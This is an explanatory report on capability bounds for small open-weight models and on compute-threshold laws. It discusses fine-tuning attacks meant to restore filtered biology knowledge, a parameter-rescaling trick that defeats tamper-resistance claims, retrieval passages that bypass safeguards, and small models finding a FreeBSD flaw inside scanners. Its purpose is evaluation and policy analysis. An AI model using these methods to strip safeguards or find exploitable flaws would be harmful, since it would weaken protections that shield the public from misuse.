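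OpenAI also did not fine-tune gpt-oss for self-improvement, the third danger it tracks, which concerns a model's ability to speed up AI research. This part of the bound is therefore a forecast. OpenAI tested gpt-oss on software and research tasks and judged that the model was far from High and that extra training was unlikely to change that. The model had already had extensive reinforcement learning on such tasks, which is a good reason to expect smaller gains than VibeThinker's base model made.

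Even for gpt-oss-120b, the result covers only the methods that one team tried in 2025. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that the cybersecurity set contained no real undiscovered flaws, and that they used simple software around the model. They also didn't try further pretraining on biology, although OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original data and roughly halved several biology datasets.

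OpenAI offers indirect evidence that more biology data wouldn't quickly improve gpt-oss's biology scores. Its o4-mini model, which had the full datasets, scored about the same on biology as gpt-oss after both had been trained to answer all requests. But the two models may differ in other ways, and halving a dataset is a small change compared with the tenfold differences in task frequency that mattered in the OLMo experiments. Continuing gpt-oss's pretraining with more biology data would have been a better test.

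### A bound with a stated fine-tuning budget

Removing the data almost entirely has a larger effect. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. For some models, they first filtered out text on biology that could be misused. On questions chosen to be hard to guess, where chance is 25%, the unfiltered model scored 43% and the filtered ones about 34%. In a harder format that didn't show the possible answers, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering didn't reduce their general abilities.

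O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the filtered topics. The filtered models still resisted relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards added after pretraining typically failed within several hundred steps. Missing knowledge can therefore persist through considerable further training, which makes it a sounder basis for a bound on capability than a model's failure to use knowledge it already has.

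O'Brien and colleagues state their budget, so others can estimate the cost of a larger attack. Their fine-tuning used less than 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining, far below the 1% of compute that Heim and Koessler consider usual for fine-tuning. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The adversary in OpenAI's study could afford thousands of such runs. O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount" and that anyone able to run 100 could easily run more.

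OpenAI's researchers expect good data to be the main obstacle. The benchmark and datasets that supplied their fine-tuning text cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material might be harder to put together. If they are right, a budget should specify the amount and quality of the data as well as the compute.

Wallace and colleagues, by contrast, assumed a large budget. O'Brien and colleagues point out that they didn't report how many examples or training steps they used, so readers can't tell how much of the seven-figure sum the team spent, or whether ten times as much training would have raised the scores. Reporting the amount of data and the number of steps narrows the conclusion from all fine-tuning to one specific attack, and lets another team repeat and extend the test.

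*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) later challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result by rescaling some of the models' parameters in a way that left every answer unchanged but altered how fast the models learned. A product of two numbers shows how this can happen. Both 2 × 2 and 8 × 0.5 equal 4, but a training step of size η changes the product a × b in proportion to η(a² + b²). That is 8η for the first pair and about 64η for the second, so the second learns roughly eight times as fast.

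After a short attack of 293 steps, the filtered model answered 45% of unseen questions correctly and the unfiltered model answered 60%. Rescaling raised the filtered model's score to 54%. When the researchers instead rescaled the unfiltered model to slow its learning, it scored only 43%, although its training data included everything the filter removed.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the original resistance was an artifact of how the parameters were represented. Their own scores don't fully support this, because the rescaled filtered model still trailed by six points on unseen questions. They also used a much shorter attack and only three runs per setting. But they show that a step count is meaningful only for a particular method of attack, and that a simple change to the method can make a model look much less resistant.

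Resistance can also be stated as a ratio between two models. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) both filtered out medical knowledge and actively suppressed it during pretraining. At 1 billion parameters, their model needed more than 20 times as many fine-tuning tokens as a filtering-only model to match an unfiltered model at predicting medical text. The ratio shows how much a safeguard adds to an attacker's work, but not whether the total exceeds the attacker's resources.

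None of these budgets covers information a model gets from outside. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Another safeguard helped against this, but none of the safeguards the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning combined with such passages.

### gpt-oss-20b and a flaw in FreeBSD

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. One of its showcase discoveries was a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, that let an attacker take over a machine remotely. Within days, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that much smaller models could recognise the same flaw, including the smaller gpt-oss model, which OpenAI had not fine-tuned.

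Fort founded AISLE, a company that finds and repairs security flaws with AI. He gave eight models the faulty function, with some explanation of its role, and asked them to assess its security. All eight found the flaw, including gpt-oss-20b. Only gpt-oss-120b fully worked out a more subtle flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, and gpt-oss-20b missed it.

Fort also tested the models on the repaired FreeBSD function. In all three runs, gpt-oss-20b reported a flaw that was no longer there, while gpt-oss-120b correctly passed the code. Because gpt-oss-20b called both versions faulty, it hasn't shown that it can tell them apart. However, in a simple exercise with a program that looks vulnerable but isn't, gpt-oss-20b gave the right answer and gpt-oss-120b the wrong one. This is only one program, and probably a familiar one, but it shows that a model that is less capable overall isn't necessarily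 less capable at every task.

The main objection to Fort's test is that he showed the models where to look. FreeBSD's core has millions of lines of code, and finding the right function is much of the work. Fort acknowledges this and calls the results an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous search.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) measured how much this help matters, using five other models and eight runs each. GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding in two runs when it was given the whole FreeBSD file and simply asked to find the vulnerability. The other four models never did. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each identified the problem in all eight runs when given only the function, though not in full detail. Semgrep didn't test either gpt-oss model.

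### What the surrounding software contributes

Fort replied in *System Over Model* with a test that didn't point the models to the function. Its scanner, about 1,700 lines of code, sends every file in a project to a model. The model first writes a short security briefing on the file, then looks for flaws with the help of worked examples. Over several more rounds, it reviews its findings and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

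With this scanner, gpt-oss-20b found the FreeBSD flaw in two of three runs on the 1,653-line file, and it no longer reported the flaw in any of the three runs on the repaired version. GPT-5.4 found the flaw in all three runs, compared with two of eight in Semgrep's test on the same file. Neither model's parameters had changed. Semgrep scored differently, counting only a model's main finding as a full success, but the scanner's instructions and repeated checks probably account for much of the improvement.

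AISLE then used GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's commercial range, to scan the whole core of FreeBSD, about 35,000 files, in ten hours. This is the strongest evidence that cheap models can find flaws without being told where they are, though it isn't direct evidence about gpt-oss-20b. Hundreds of findings passed the model's own review, but many were wrong. People using AI coding assistants then checked the 30 to 40 highest-ranked findings.

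Several of these were real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the security team was investigating another that had been in the code for about 26 years. When Fort later gave gpt-oss-20b the file with the older bug, the model found it in all three runs. This work, including a similar scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees, not counting human effort.

A security researcher who writes as clearbluejar independently tested the scanner on about 50 files, including the faulty one. In the first run with gpt-oss-20b, described in clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested*, the model proposed 173 possible flaws and kept 21 after review. The real flaw was among the 173, but the scanner dropped it because the model judged it valid in one round of review and uncertain in the other two. When clearbluejar repeated the review, the real flaw survived 11 times out of 14.

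One test was a poor guide to what the model could do, as with training runs that differ only in seed. But repeating the scan doesn't solve the problem of false alarms. Another model, Gemma 4 31B, kept 30 findings in its first run. When clearbluejar checked them against the code, only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the famous flaw.

So clearbluejar added another stage, in which the same model had to trace each finding back to a point that an attacker could reach. This cut gpt-oss-20b's findings from 21 to 4, few enough for a person to check easily by hand. When given the real flaw to check, the new stage kept it. The experiments cost about $12 in total.

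The extra software here is ordinary code, unlike the reward model in the persuasion experiments, and the small model makes each judgement itself, so the whole system still has few parameters. The improvement also needed no fine-tuning. An evaluator who tests gpt-oss-20b with a single question and one who tests it inside a good scanner would reach quite different conclusions about the same model. OpenAI tried some additional software around gpt-oss-120b in its cybersecurity tests, with only minor gains, but it could not have tested the scanners that outsiders wrote eight months later.

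Everyone in this dispute has a commercial interest in it. AISLE argues that the system around the model matters more than the model itself, and it sells such a system. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools and concludes that models work better when other software first picks out the places to examine. The third party, clearbluejar, teaches a paid course on building systems around models. AISLE and clearbluejar have published their code, and Semgrep has published its test materials, so others can check the results.

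### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

Recognising a flaw, or even finding one in a large project, is only part of an attack. The attacker must also write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Fort asked models to reason about how an attack on FreeBSD might work, but he didn't have them build or run one, and none of them found Mythos's solution to the hardest step.

Anthropic's tests show that a model can find software flaws yet rarely be able to exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6 had found flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. If a large model can find flaws that it almost never exploits, gpt-oss-20b's success at recognising one is little evidence that it could carry out an attack. To find out, an evaluator would have to give it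 tools and a test system to attack, which neither AISLE nor its critics did.

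## Laws that use parameter counts and training compute as thresholds

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b under its own policy. Laws that could require such tests mostly apply above a fixed amount of training compute. The lowest threshold for required testing is the European Union's, at 10^25 FLOP, and gpt-oss-120b probably falls below it. OpenAI reported using 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At its full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs just under 10^15 FLOP per second, so the total is about 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at most.

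### The rules and their status

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute line (FLOP) | Main duties above the line | Other criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological-sequence models | report to the government | "tens of billions" of parameters in a definition |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | applies since August 2025 | 10^23 | documentation, copyright policy | must generate text, speech, images or video |
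| EU AI Act, systemic risk | applies since August 2025 | 10^25 | evaluate the model, reduce risks, report incidents, secure the model | the Commission can add models below the line |
| California's SB 53 | in force since January 2026 | 10^26 | publish safety information, report incidents | extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| New York's RAISE Act | takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | publish a safety framework, report incidents | revenue above $500 million |

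Of these laws, only President Biden's order of October 2023 put a parameter count in its main definition. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that had at least tens of billions of parameters and performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that seriously threaten security. A separate clause set the compute thresholds for reporting. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the parameters, and what their safety tests found. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*).

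The lower threshold covered models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA and proteins. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools generally need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and they doubt that compute is a good guide to how dangerous these tools are. Data quality matters more for these tools than for general-purpose models, and their scaling laws are less firmly established.

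The EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP creates only a presumption of "systemic risk". A developer whose model crosses it must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include parameter count, data quality, capabilities and number of users. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties.

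SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Every developer with a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The RAISE Act uses the same two thresholds but requires incident reports within 72 hours.

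### A filter or a ceiling

The compute thresholds in these laws determine who must test or report. They become capability ceilings if someone treats them as evidence that models below them are safe. California's legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and may need further legislation.

The parameter count in the US order came closer to being a capability ceiling. The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model required both size and dangerous ability, so a 3-billion-parameter model would not have qualified even if tests had shown that it could help build a weapon.

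A threshold meant to select models for closer scrutiny can also be misread as a limit on what models below it can do. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts and regulators might treat compute as a proxy for risk even where no law sets a threshold. A developer could then cite low compute as a reason for not testing. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same 10^26-operation threshold but lighter duties.

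### Where a 3-billion-parameter model falls

VibeThinker-3B, which scored about as well as far larger models on competition mathematics, started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-3B. Alibaba reports up to 18 trillion tokens of pretraining for the Qwen2.5 family and another 5.5 trillion for the Coder models. The usual approximation gives

6 × (3 × 10^9) × (23.5 × 10^12) ≈ 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP

| Line | The model's compute relative to the line | Tokens a 3-billion-parameter model would need to reach it |
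|---|---|---|
| 10^23 (EU, general-purpose) | 4.2 times the line | 5.6 trillion |
| 10^25 (EU, systemic risk) | 1/24 of the line | 560 trillion |
| 10^26 (California, New York, former US order) | about 1/240 of the line | 5,600 trillion |

The model also exceeds the 10^23 threshold in the US order, but that threshold would not have applied because the model was not trained mainly on biological sequences. A developer would have to train it on over 20 times as much text as Alibaba used to reach even 10^25. In practice, the higher thresholds therefore exempt all models of this size.

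Post-training can greatly improve a model while adding little to its training compute. VibeThinker-1.5B made one of the largest gains from post-training on record, and Sina Weibo spent $7,800 on it. At Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, that would buy about 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP. Pretraining a model of that size on 18 trillion tokens takes about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so post-training added about 7%. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines generally treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new one if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. VibeThinker's post-training would fall far below that threshold.

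It is harder to decide how much of a larger model's compute to count when a smaller model learns from its outputs, as VibeThinker did from solutions written by larger models. The AI Act's preamble says that the total should include compute used to generate synthetic data, but doesn't specify how much of the larger model's own training to count. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that distillation and similar methods can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten, and proposes that regulators adjust for this. The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million. Later amendments brought its definitions closer to California's and replaced such spending tests with a revenue threshold. VibeThinker's post-training cost less than 0.01% of that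 threshold, so neither the proposed adjustment nor the $5 million test would have brought it under regulation.

### How fast a threshold goes out of date

Developers need less compute each year to reach a given level of performance, because they find better architectures, data and training methods. Suppose the compute needed falls g-fold a year. After t years it has fallen by a factor of g^t, so a threshold is out by a factor of ten when g^t = 10, which gives

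t = 1/log10(g) years

The most widely used estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who found in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the compute needed for a given pretraining loss halved about every eight months. Their 95% interval runs from 5 to 14 months:

| Halving time | g | Years until a threshold is out by a factor of ten | Compute in December 2026 for what took 10^25 FLOP in mid-2024 |
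|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 3.9 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.2 | 7.6 × 10^23 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 × 10^23 |

On the central estimate, a model that only just crossed the EU's threshold when the Act became law would now need less than twice the pretraining compute used for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B.

The table assumes that progress since 2023 has continued at the earlier rate and helps models of every size equally. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that much of this progress helps large training runs more than small ones. The rate probably also differs between abilities, since small models have improved far more at competition mathematics than at factual recall. A threshold for a danger that depends mainly on stored knowledge may therefore remain useful for much longer than one for a danger that depends on reasoning.

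Cheaper hardware is easy to confuse with g, but it lowers the cost of each FLOP, not the number needed. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, assume that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much arithmetic each year. Combined with a g of 2.8, this cuts the cost of training a model to a given level about 3.9-fold a year.

The price of getting an answer from a trained model falls even faster. Gundlach and colleagues use a ninefold yearly drop, the slowest in the range they considered, and Epoch AI's latest estimate, from September 2026, is about 13-fold for a given benchmark score. These figures also reflect competition between sellers and cheaper ways to run models. The formula uses the fall in training compute, so putting 13 into it would wrongly suggest that a training threshold is out by a factor of ten in under 11 months.

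More models will exceed a fixed compute threshold over time, even as abilities that once required that much compute become achievable with less. Pistillo and Villalobos counted around 20 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 by the end of 2028, with 81 above 10^26. Regulators therefore have reason to lower a threshold, to keep it at the same level of ability, and reason to raise it, to keep the number of regulated companies manageable. Heim and Koessler add that society may get better at defending itself against a given ability, which would also justify a higher threshold. The AI Act lets the Commission change its threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, but doesn't say whether to raise or lower it.

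### Hooker's critique and the defence of a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, calls current thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argues that the relationship between compute and risk changes too fast for a fixed threshold, that researchers are bad at predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government has justified its choice of 10^25 or 10^26. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of private data, occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

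Her examples of small models beating large ones are stronger evidence against parameter thresholds than against compute thresholds. She notes that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. But BLOOM's training used only about 366 billion tokens, or 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about half the compute of Llama-3 8B. Measured by compute, BLOOM is a modest model. Falcon 180B is better evidence against compute thresholds. Llama-3 8B outperforms it, even though Falcon's 3.5 trillion training tokens imply about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, five times as much compute as Llama-3 8B used.

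Hooker proposes a threshold set at a percentile of the models released each year, along with an index that combines several measures of risk. A percentile would limit the number of regulated models. But the threshold would rise as the largest training runs grew, so more models with a given dangerous ability would fall below it. The index could identify some of these models if someone tested them.

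Heim and Koessler think Hooker misjudges the purpose of compute thresholds, which they want used only as a first filter. They compare the thresholds to other screening rules, such as the EU's extra duties for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users. In their view, a developer whose model crosses a threshold should be able to drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They reject "effective compute", which adjusts for better algorithms, because nobody agrees on how to measure it.

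They expected that post-training was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of scaling. That prediction has held up poorly in at least one field, competition mathematics, where VibeThinker-1.5B overtook the first version of DeepSeek's R1, which has more than 400 times as many parameters. They also expected larger models to gain from the same methods and keep their lead, which has held up better. When VibeThinker-1.5B came out, an updated R1 with no more parameters than the original was already ahead of it.

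How much harm a mistake does depends on what the threshold triggers. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, distinguish rules that restrict what a developer may do from rules about process, such as registration. If a registration rule covers a harmless model, a company does some unnecessary paperwork and the government learns something about the industry. This is a good defence of having a threshold at all, but it doesn't address the problem small models pose, which is that dangerous models can fall below the threshold.

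### Why not lower the line?

A threshold of about 10^23 FLOP would cover most well-trained 3-billion-parameter models. Puri explains why strict controls at low levels of compute would burden ordinary work. He estimated the computing needed for several kinds of attack, including disinformation campaigns, fraud with cloned voices and targeted scam emails, assuming models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. Ten Nvidia V100s, older chips that cost a few thousand dollars second-hand for the set, could handle any of these attacks. He then measured the computing used for ordinary work such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems, and every task needed more than any of the attacks. A single academic experiment used enough computing to generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

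Any limit on computing low enough to stop the attacks would therefore stop the ordinary work first. Puri grants that models of this size have not been fully shown to be capable of the attacks. His comparison mostly concerns the computing needed to run models, so it applies more directly to controls on chips than to training thresholds. But a low training threshold would have a similar problem, since it would cover many harmless models for each dangerous one. The EU's 10^23 threshold is workable because it mainly requires documentation.

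Training-compute thresholds also leave out the compute used to run a model. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each answer can make up for about a hundredfold cut in training compute. On that estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could sometimes perform like one trained with 10^26. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could undermine the whole approach of regulating by training compute, though it notes that the gains from extra compute level off unless researchers find ways to use it. A law could count this compute too, but the same model would then be above the threshold for one user and below it for another.

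### Do small developers catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues argue that cheap models will eventually come close to the best ones. They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with one whose spending grows 3.57-fold a year. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms. The gap in loss after t years is

gap = A × [(g_h × g_a)^t × C0]^(−α) − A × [(g_h × g_a × g_i)^t × C0]^(−α)

Here C0 is the starting compute of 10^20 FLOP, g_h = 1.4 is the yearly gain from hardware, g_a = 2.8 the gain from algorithms and g_i = 3.57 the growth in spending. The constants A = 1,070 and α = 0.155 come from a scaling law. Leaving out the loss that no model can remove, the formula gives:

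| Years | Ratio of spending | Loss of the $1,000 model | Loss of the frontier model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 45 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The gap peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the difference in spending keeps growing. With an older scaling law, the peak comes after about ten years.

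A developer spending $1,000 would need 34 years to go from 10^20 to 10^25 FLOP through better hardware alone. If algorithms also improve, the developer could match the loss of a current 10^25 FLOP model in a little over eight years using less than 2 × 10^21 FLOP, so a legal threshold based on training compute would not reflect that the developer had caught up.

However, the argument assumes a fixed budget, not a fixed number of parameters. A developer with $1,000 can train larger models as computing gets cheaper, so the result doesn't imply that a 3-billion-parameter model will catch up. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, the gap to the best score on MMLU-Pro narrowed quickly among models at a similar price per token. When they grouped models by parameter count instead, the data were inconclusive, and the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

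A small gap in average loss can also hide a large gap in ability, as it does for tasks that are rare in pretraining data. Fogelson and colleagues, including all three people who made the original argument, have since narrowed the claim. They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as the share of questions a model gets right. On a measure without an upper limit, the gap closes only if scores grow more slowly than log(log(compute)), which rarely happens.

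Two models can score nearly the same on one measure and very differently on another. If a model fails each step of a task with a small probability ε, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. A model that fails on 1% of steps can therefore manage about 69 steps, and one that fails on 0.1% can manage about 693, even though their single-step scores are 99% and 99.9%.

Whether a model's absolute ability or its lead over other models matters more depends on the danger. If most of the harm becomes possible once a model can guide a novice through a fixed laboratory procedure, small developers will eventually build such a model, and a compute threshold gives only temporary protection. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before an ability becomes common a "governance window", in which a few large companies can learn to handle it. In an attack on a network whose defenders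 also use AI, having the more capable model may matter more than reaching a fixed level of ability, and the largest models could keep their advantage.

### Which models reach new dangers first

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives the main reply to the critics, which is that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. Heim and Koessler also think it is most important to cover models beyond the current frontier, because nobody knows yet what they can do.

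Recent cases support this, because in each one a large model had the ability first, and a small model came close only with a large model's help or after people knew what to look for. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw before anyone showed that gpt-oss-20b could recognise it. VibeThinker learned from stronger models' solutions, and the small Llama needed GPT-4o to choose its most persuasive replies.

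But a threshold that covers the first model with a dangerous ability may miss smaller models that gain it later. Fogelson and colleagues note that open models have often matched the abilities of leading proprietary ones in less than a year. If tests of a model above the threshold reveal a new dangerous ability, regulators therefore have perhaps a few months to find out which smaller models could learn it, and none of the compute thresholds in these laws requires anyone to check those models.

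The reply is also weaker for specialised models. A biological tool may depend more on unusual data than on a large training run, so there is less reason to expect the danger to appear first in a general-purpose model above 10^26 FLOP. The revoked US order set a separate threshold for such models, but neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act has one.

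## How to state a bound on what a model class could be trained to do

When tests of a large model reveal a new dangerous ability, regulators need to know which smaller models could learn it. A useful bound gives the highest score that any model in a class could reach and the conditions under which this holds. A model class is all models that share stated limits, such as a maximum size, however they were trained. A claim such as "models under 3 billion parameters cannot do this" is little help because it leaves out the training recipe, the attacker's resources and the date.

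The evidence for such a bound can be of three kinds:

| Kind of bound | Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search bound | Our team tried these recipes with this budget and never exceeded this score | training runs | a better recipe or a larger budget |
| Limit in principle | No setting of the parameters could do the task under these conditions | a proof, or a measured limit on storage | tools, written steps or a different architecture |
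| Forecast bound | No model in the class will exceed this score before this date | a trend in past results, plus a safety margin | a break in the trend |

A search over training recipes gives only a lower bound on capability, because a recipe the team didn't try might score higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". To get an upper bound from a search, an evaluator has to assume that attackers won't search much better than the evaluator did.

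### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Only a limit in principle holds for every training recipe. One such limit is the amount of knowledge the parameters can store, and another comes from the number of layers.

A transformer runs each token through a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a fixed number of sequential rounds of computation before producing the next token, however long the question is. Each round can do a great deal of work in parallel. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps within TC0, the class of problems that very shallow, highly parallel circuits can solve.

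*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) gives an example of a problem that probably lies outside TC0, tracking the order of some objects through a series of rearrangements. A network can save time by combining the rearrangements in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on. Eight rearrangements take three rounds, 1,024 take ten, and about a million take 20. The number of rounds grows with the number of rearrangements, but the number of layers doesn't, so a transformer that answers immediately should fail when there are enough rearrangements. This conclusion depends on the unproved conjecture that circuits whose depth grows slowly with the input can solve problems that fixed-depth circuits can't. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) calls the conjecture widely believed.

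If the conjecture is true, every transformer with a fixed number of layers, including the largest models, will fail at some length. The conjecture doesn't give that length for a model with 3 billion parameters or for one with a trillion, so it doesn't set a capability ceiling based on model size.

Letting the model write out intermediate steps removes most of the limit. If it writes down the new order after each rearrangement, each step only requires applying one rearrangement to the previous order, which a tiny network can do. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) cites a proof that transformers whose number of written steps can grow polynomially with input length can solve exactly the problems in P, which are those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. With unlimited steps, transformers can simulate any computer program.

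The difference is large in practice too. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment in which a 6-billion-parameter model scored 20.6% on GSM8K's word problems with written steps, but only 5.2% after researchers fine-tuned it to answer directly. In another experiment, the success rate of Codex, an early OpenAI programming model, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation the researchers added to a chain. At that rate, four extra operations would cut it by a factor of 16 to 81.

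An evaluator should state how many chain-of-thought steps the model may write. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) proves that even a small increase in the number of steps lets transformers solve problems they couldn't solve before. Models can also gain extra steps without writing them out. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) discusses looped models, which run the same layers several times before answering, and a model that can run code can leave a long calculation to the computer.

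These proofs concern which solutions a network can represent, but training may never find them. Models that learn to write out their steps still often fail on inputs longer than those they trained on. But because an attacker can have a model write out steps, run code and search the web, theoretical limits rule out few dangerous tasks. For the tasks they don't rule out, evaluators have to rely on searches and forecasts.

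### Choosing the class and the score

The evaluator first decides which systems the claim covers. For a size limit, the evaluator should state whether it counts total or active parameters, and should also set a limit on training compute. The class should include models that learned from stronger ones, as VibeThinker-3B did. The evaluator must also list the tools the model may use and state whether it may run alongside a second model, such as the reward model that helped the small Llama persuade people.

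The attacker's budget determines which training recipes are realistic. At Heim and Koessler's price for computing, repeating the pretraining of Qwen2.5-Coder-3B would cost about $300,000. An attacker with $10,000 therefore has to start from someone else's model, while one with $1 million could pretrain a new model and choose how often the dangerous task appears in its data.

The next part of the bound is the task. Evaluators usually can't test the real harm, so they choose a proxy, a safer task that needs similar skills. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that nobody can check whether an amateur could build a biological weapon with a model's help, but a tester can ask the model exam questions about the process. A model's failure on the proxy is reassuring only if the proxy is no harder than the real task.

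The evaluator should also decide before testing what score would be worrying. A task should count as solved if the model succeeds within as many attempts as the attacker could make. DeepMind's researchers recommend scoring partial progress as well, for example by setting milestones within a long task.

### Searching for a better recipe

It makes sense to start with post-training, because it can produce very large gains for little money. The evaluator fine-tunes the model on worked solutions from the strongest available teacher, then adds reinforcement learning if software can check the answers. The evaluator can also vary the number of passes through the data, the order of the examples, the answer format, and whether training gradually removes the written steps. If the attacker could afford pretraining, the evaluator should also pretrain some models, varying how often the task appears in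 the data.

Trying every combination soon takes too much compute. Four choices with three options each make 81 recipes, and 30 seeds for each would take 2,430 runs. Trying many recipes at small scale and rerunning only the most promising takes less compute. But a single trial can miss a good recipe, as it usually would have missed repetition on the eigenvalue task.

The evaluator can check the search by applying it to a harmless task that small models are known to learn only with an unusual training recipe. Long multiplication would have been a good choice before Deng and colleagues published their staged-deletion method. A second team could supply a task whose recipe the searchers don't know. If the searchers fail to find it, their failure on the dangerous task is only weak evidence that small models can't learn it.

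Once the evaluator has settled on a recipe, the next step is to repeat it with many seeds and record the best score, because an attacker can keep the best run too. Suppose the evaluator wants to be 95% confident that an attacker has less than a 10% chance of beating that score by luck with the same recipe. The number of runs needed is then

evaluator's runs / attacker's runs = log(0.05) / log(0.9) ≈ 28

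The evaluator then repeats the search at several budgets and fits a curve to the best scores. If scores level off well before the attacker's budget, extra effort with the same methods will probably add little. If scores are still rising, the last one isn't a limit for anyone with a larger budget. If they all stay at chance, the evaluator has no trend to fit, as with the emergence law, and can report only that the search failed.

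Finally, the evaluator adds a margin for methods nobody has tried yet, sets an expiry date for the claim, and lists events that would require reviewing it sooner.

### An invented example

Suppose that someone claims, "Models under 3 billion parameters cannot write working exploits." An evaluator tests this on 200 newly written programs, each with one flaw. The model gets the source code and a description of the flaw, and has to produce an attack that works. The evaluator decides in advance that a score of 50% would be worrying. After trying 60 recipes at $100 each, the evaluator runs the best one with 30 seeds at each of three budgets:

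| Computing cost per run | Best score in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| $100 | 2% |
| $1,000 | 5% |
| $10,000 | 12% |

The scores are still rising, and the trend is easiest to see in the odds of success:

odds = score / (1 − score)

Each tenfold increase in spending multiplies the odds by about 2.6. With only 200 programs, the true score behind the measured 12% could be as high as 17%, or odds of 0.205. The evaluator then assumes that new methods could make each dollar ten times as effective within six months. This is a judgement, loosely based on the five- to twentyfold range Heim and Koessler cite for post-training improvements. The odds become 0.205 × 2.6 ≈ 0.53, or a score of 35%.

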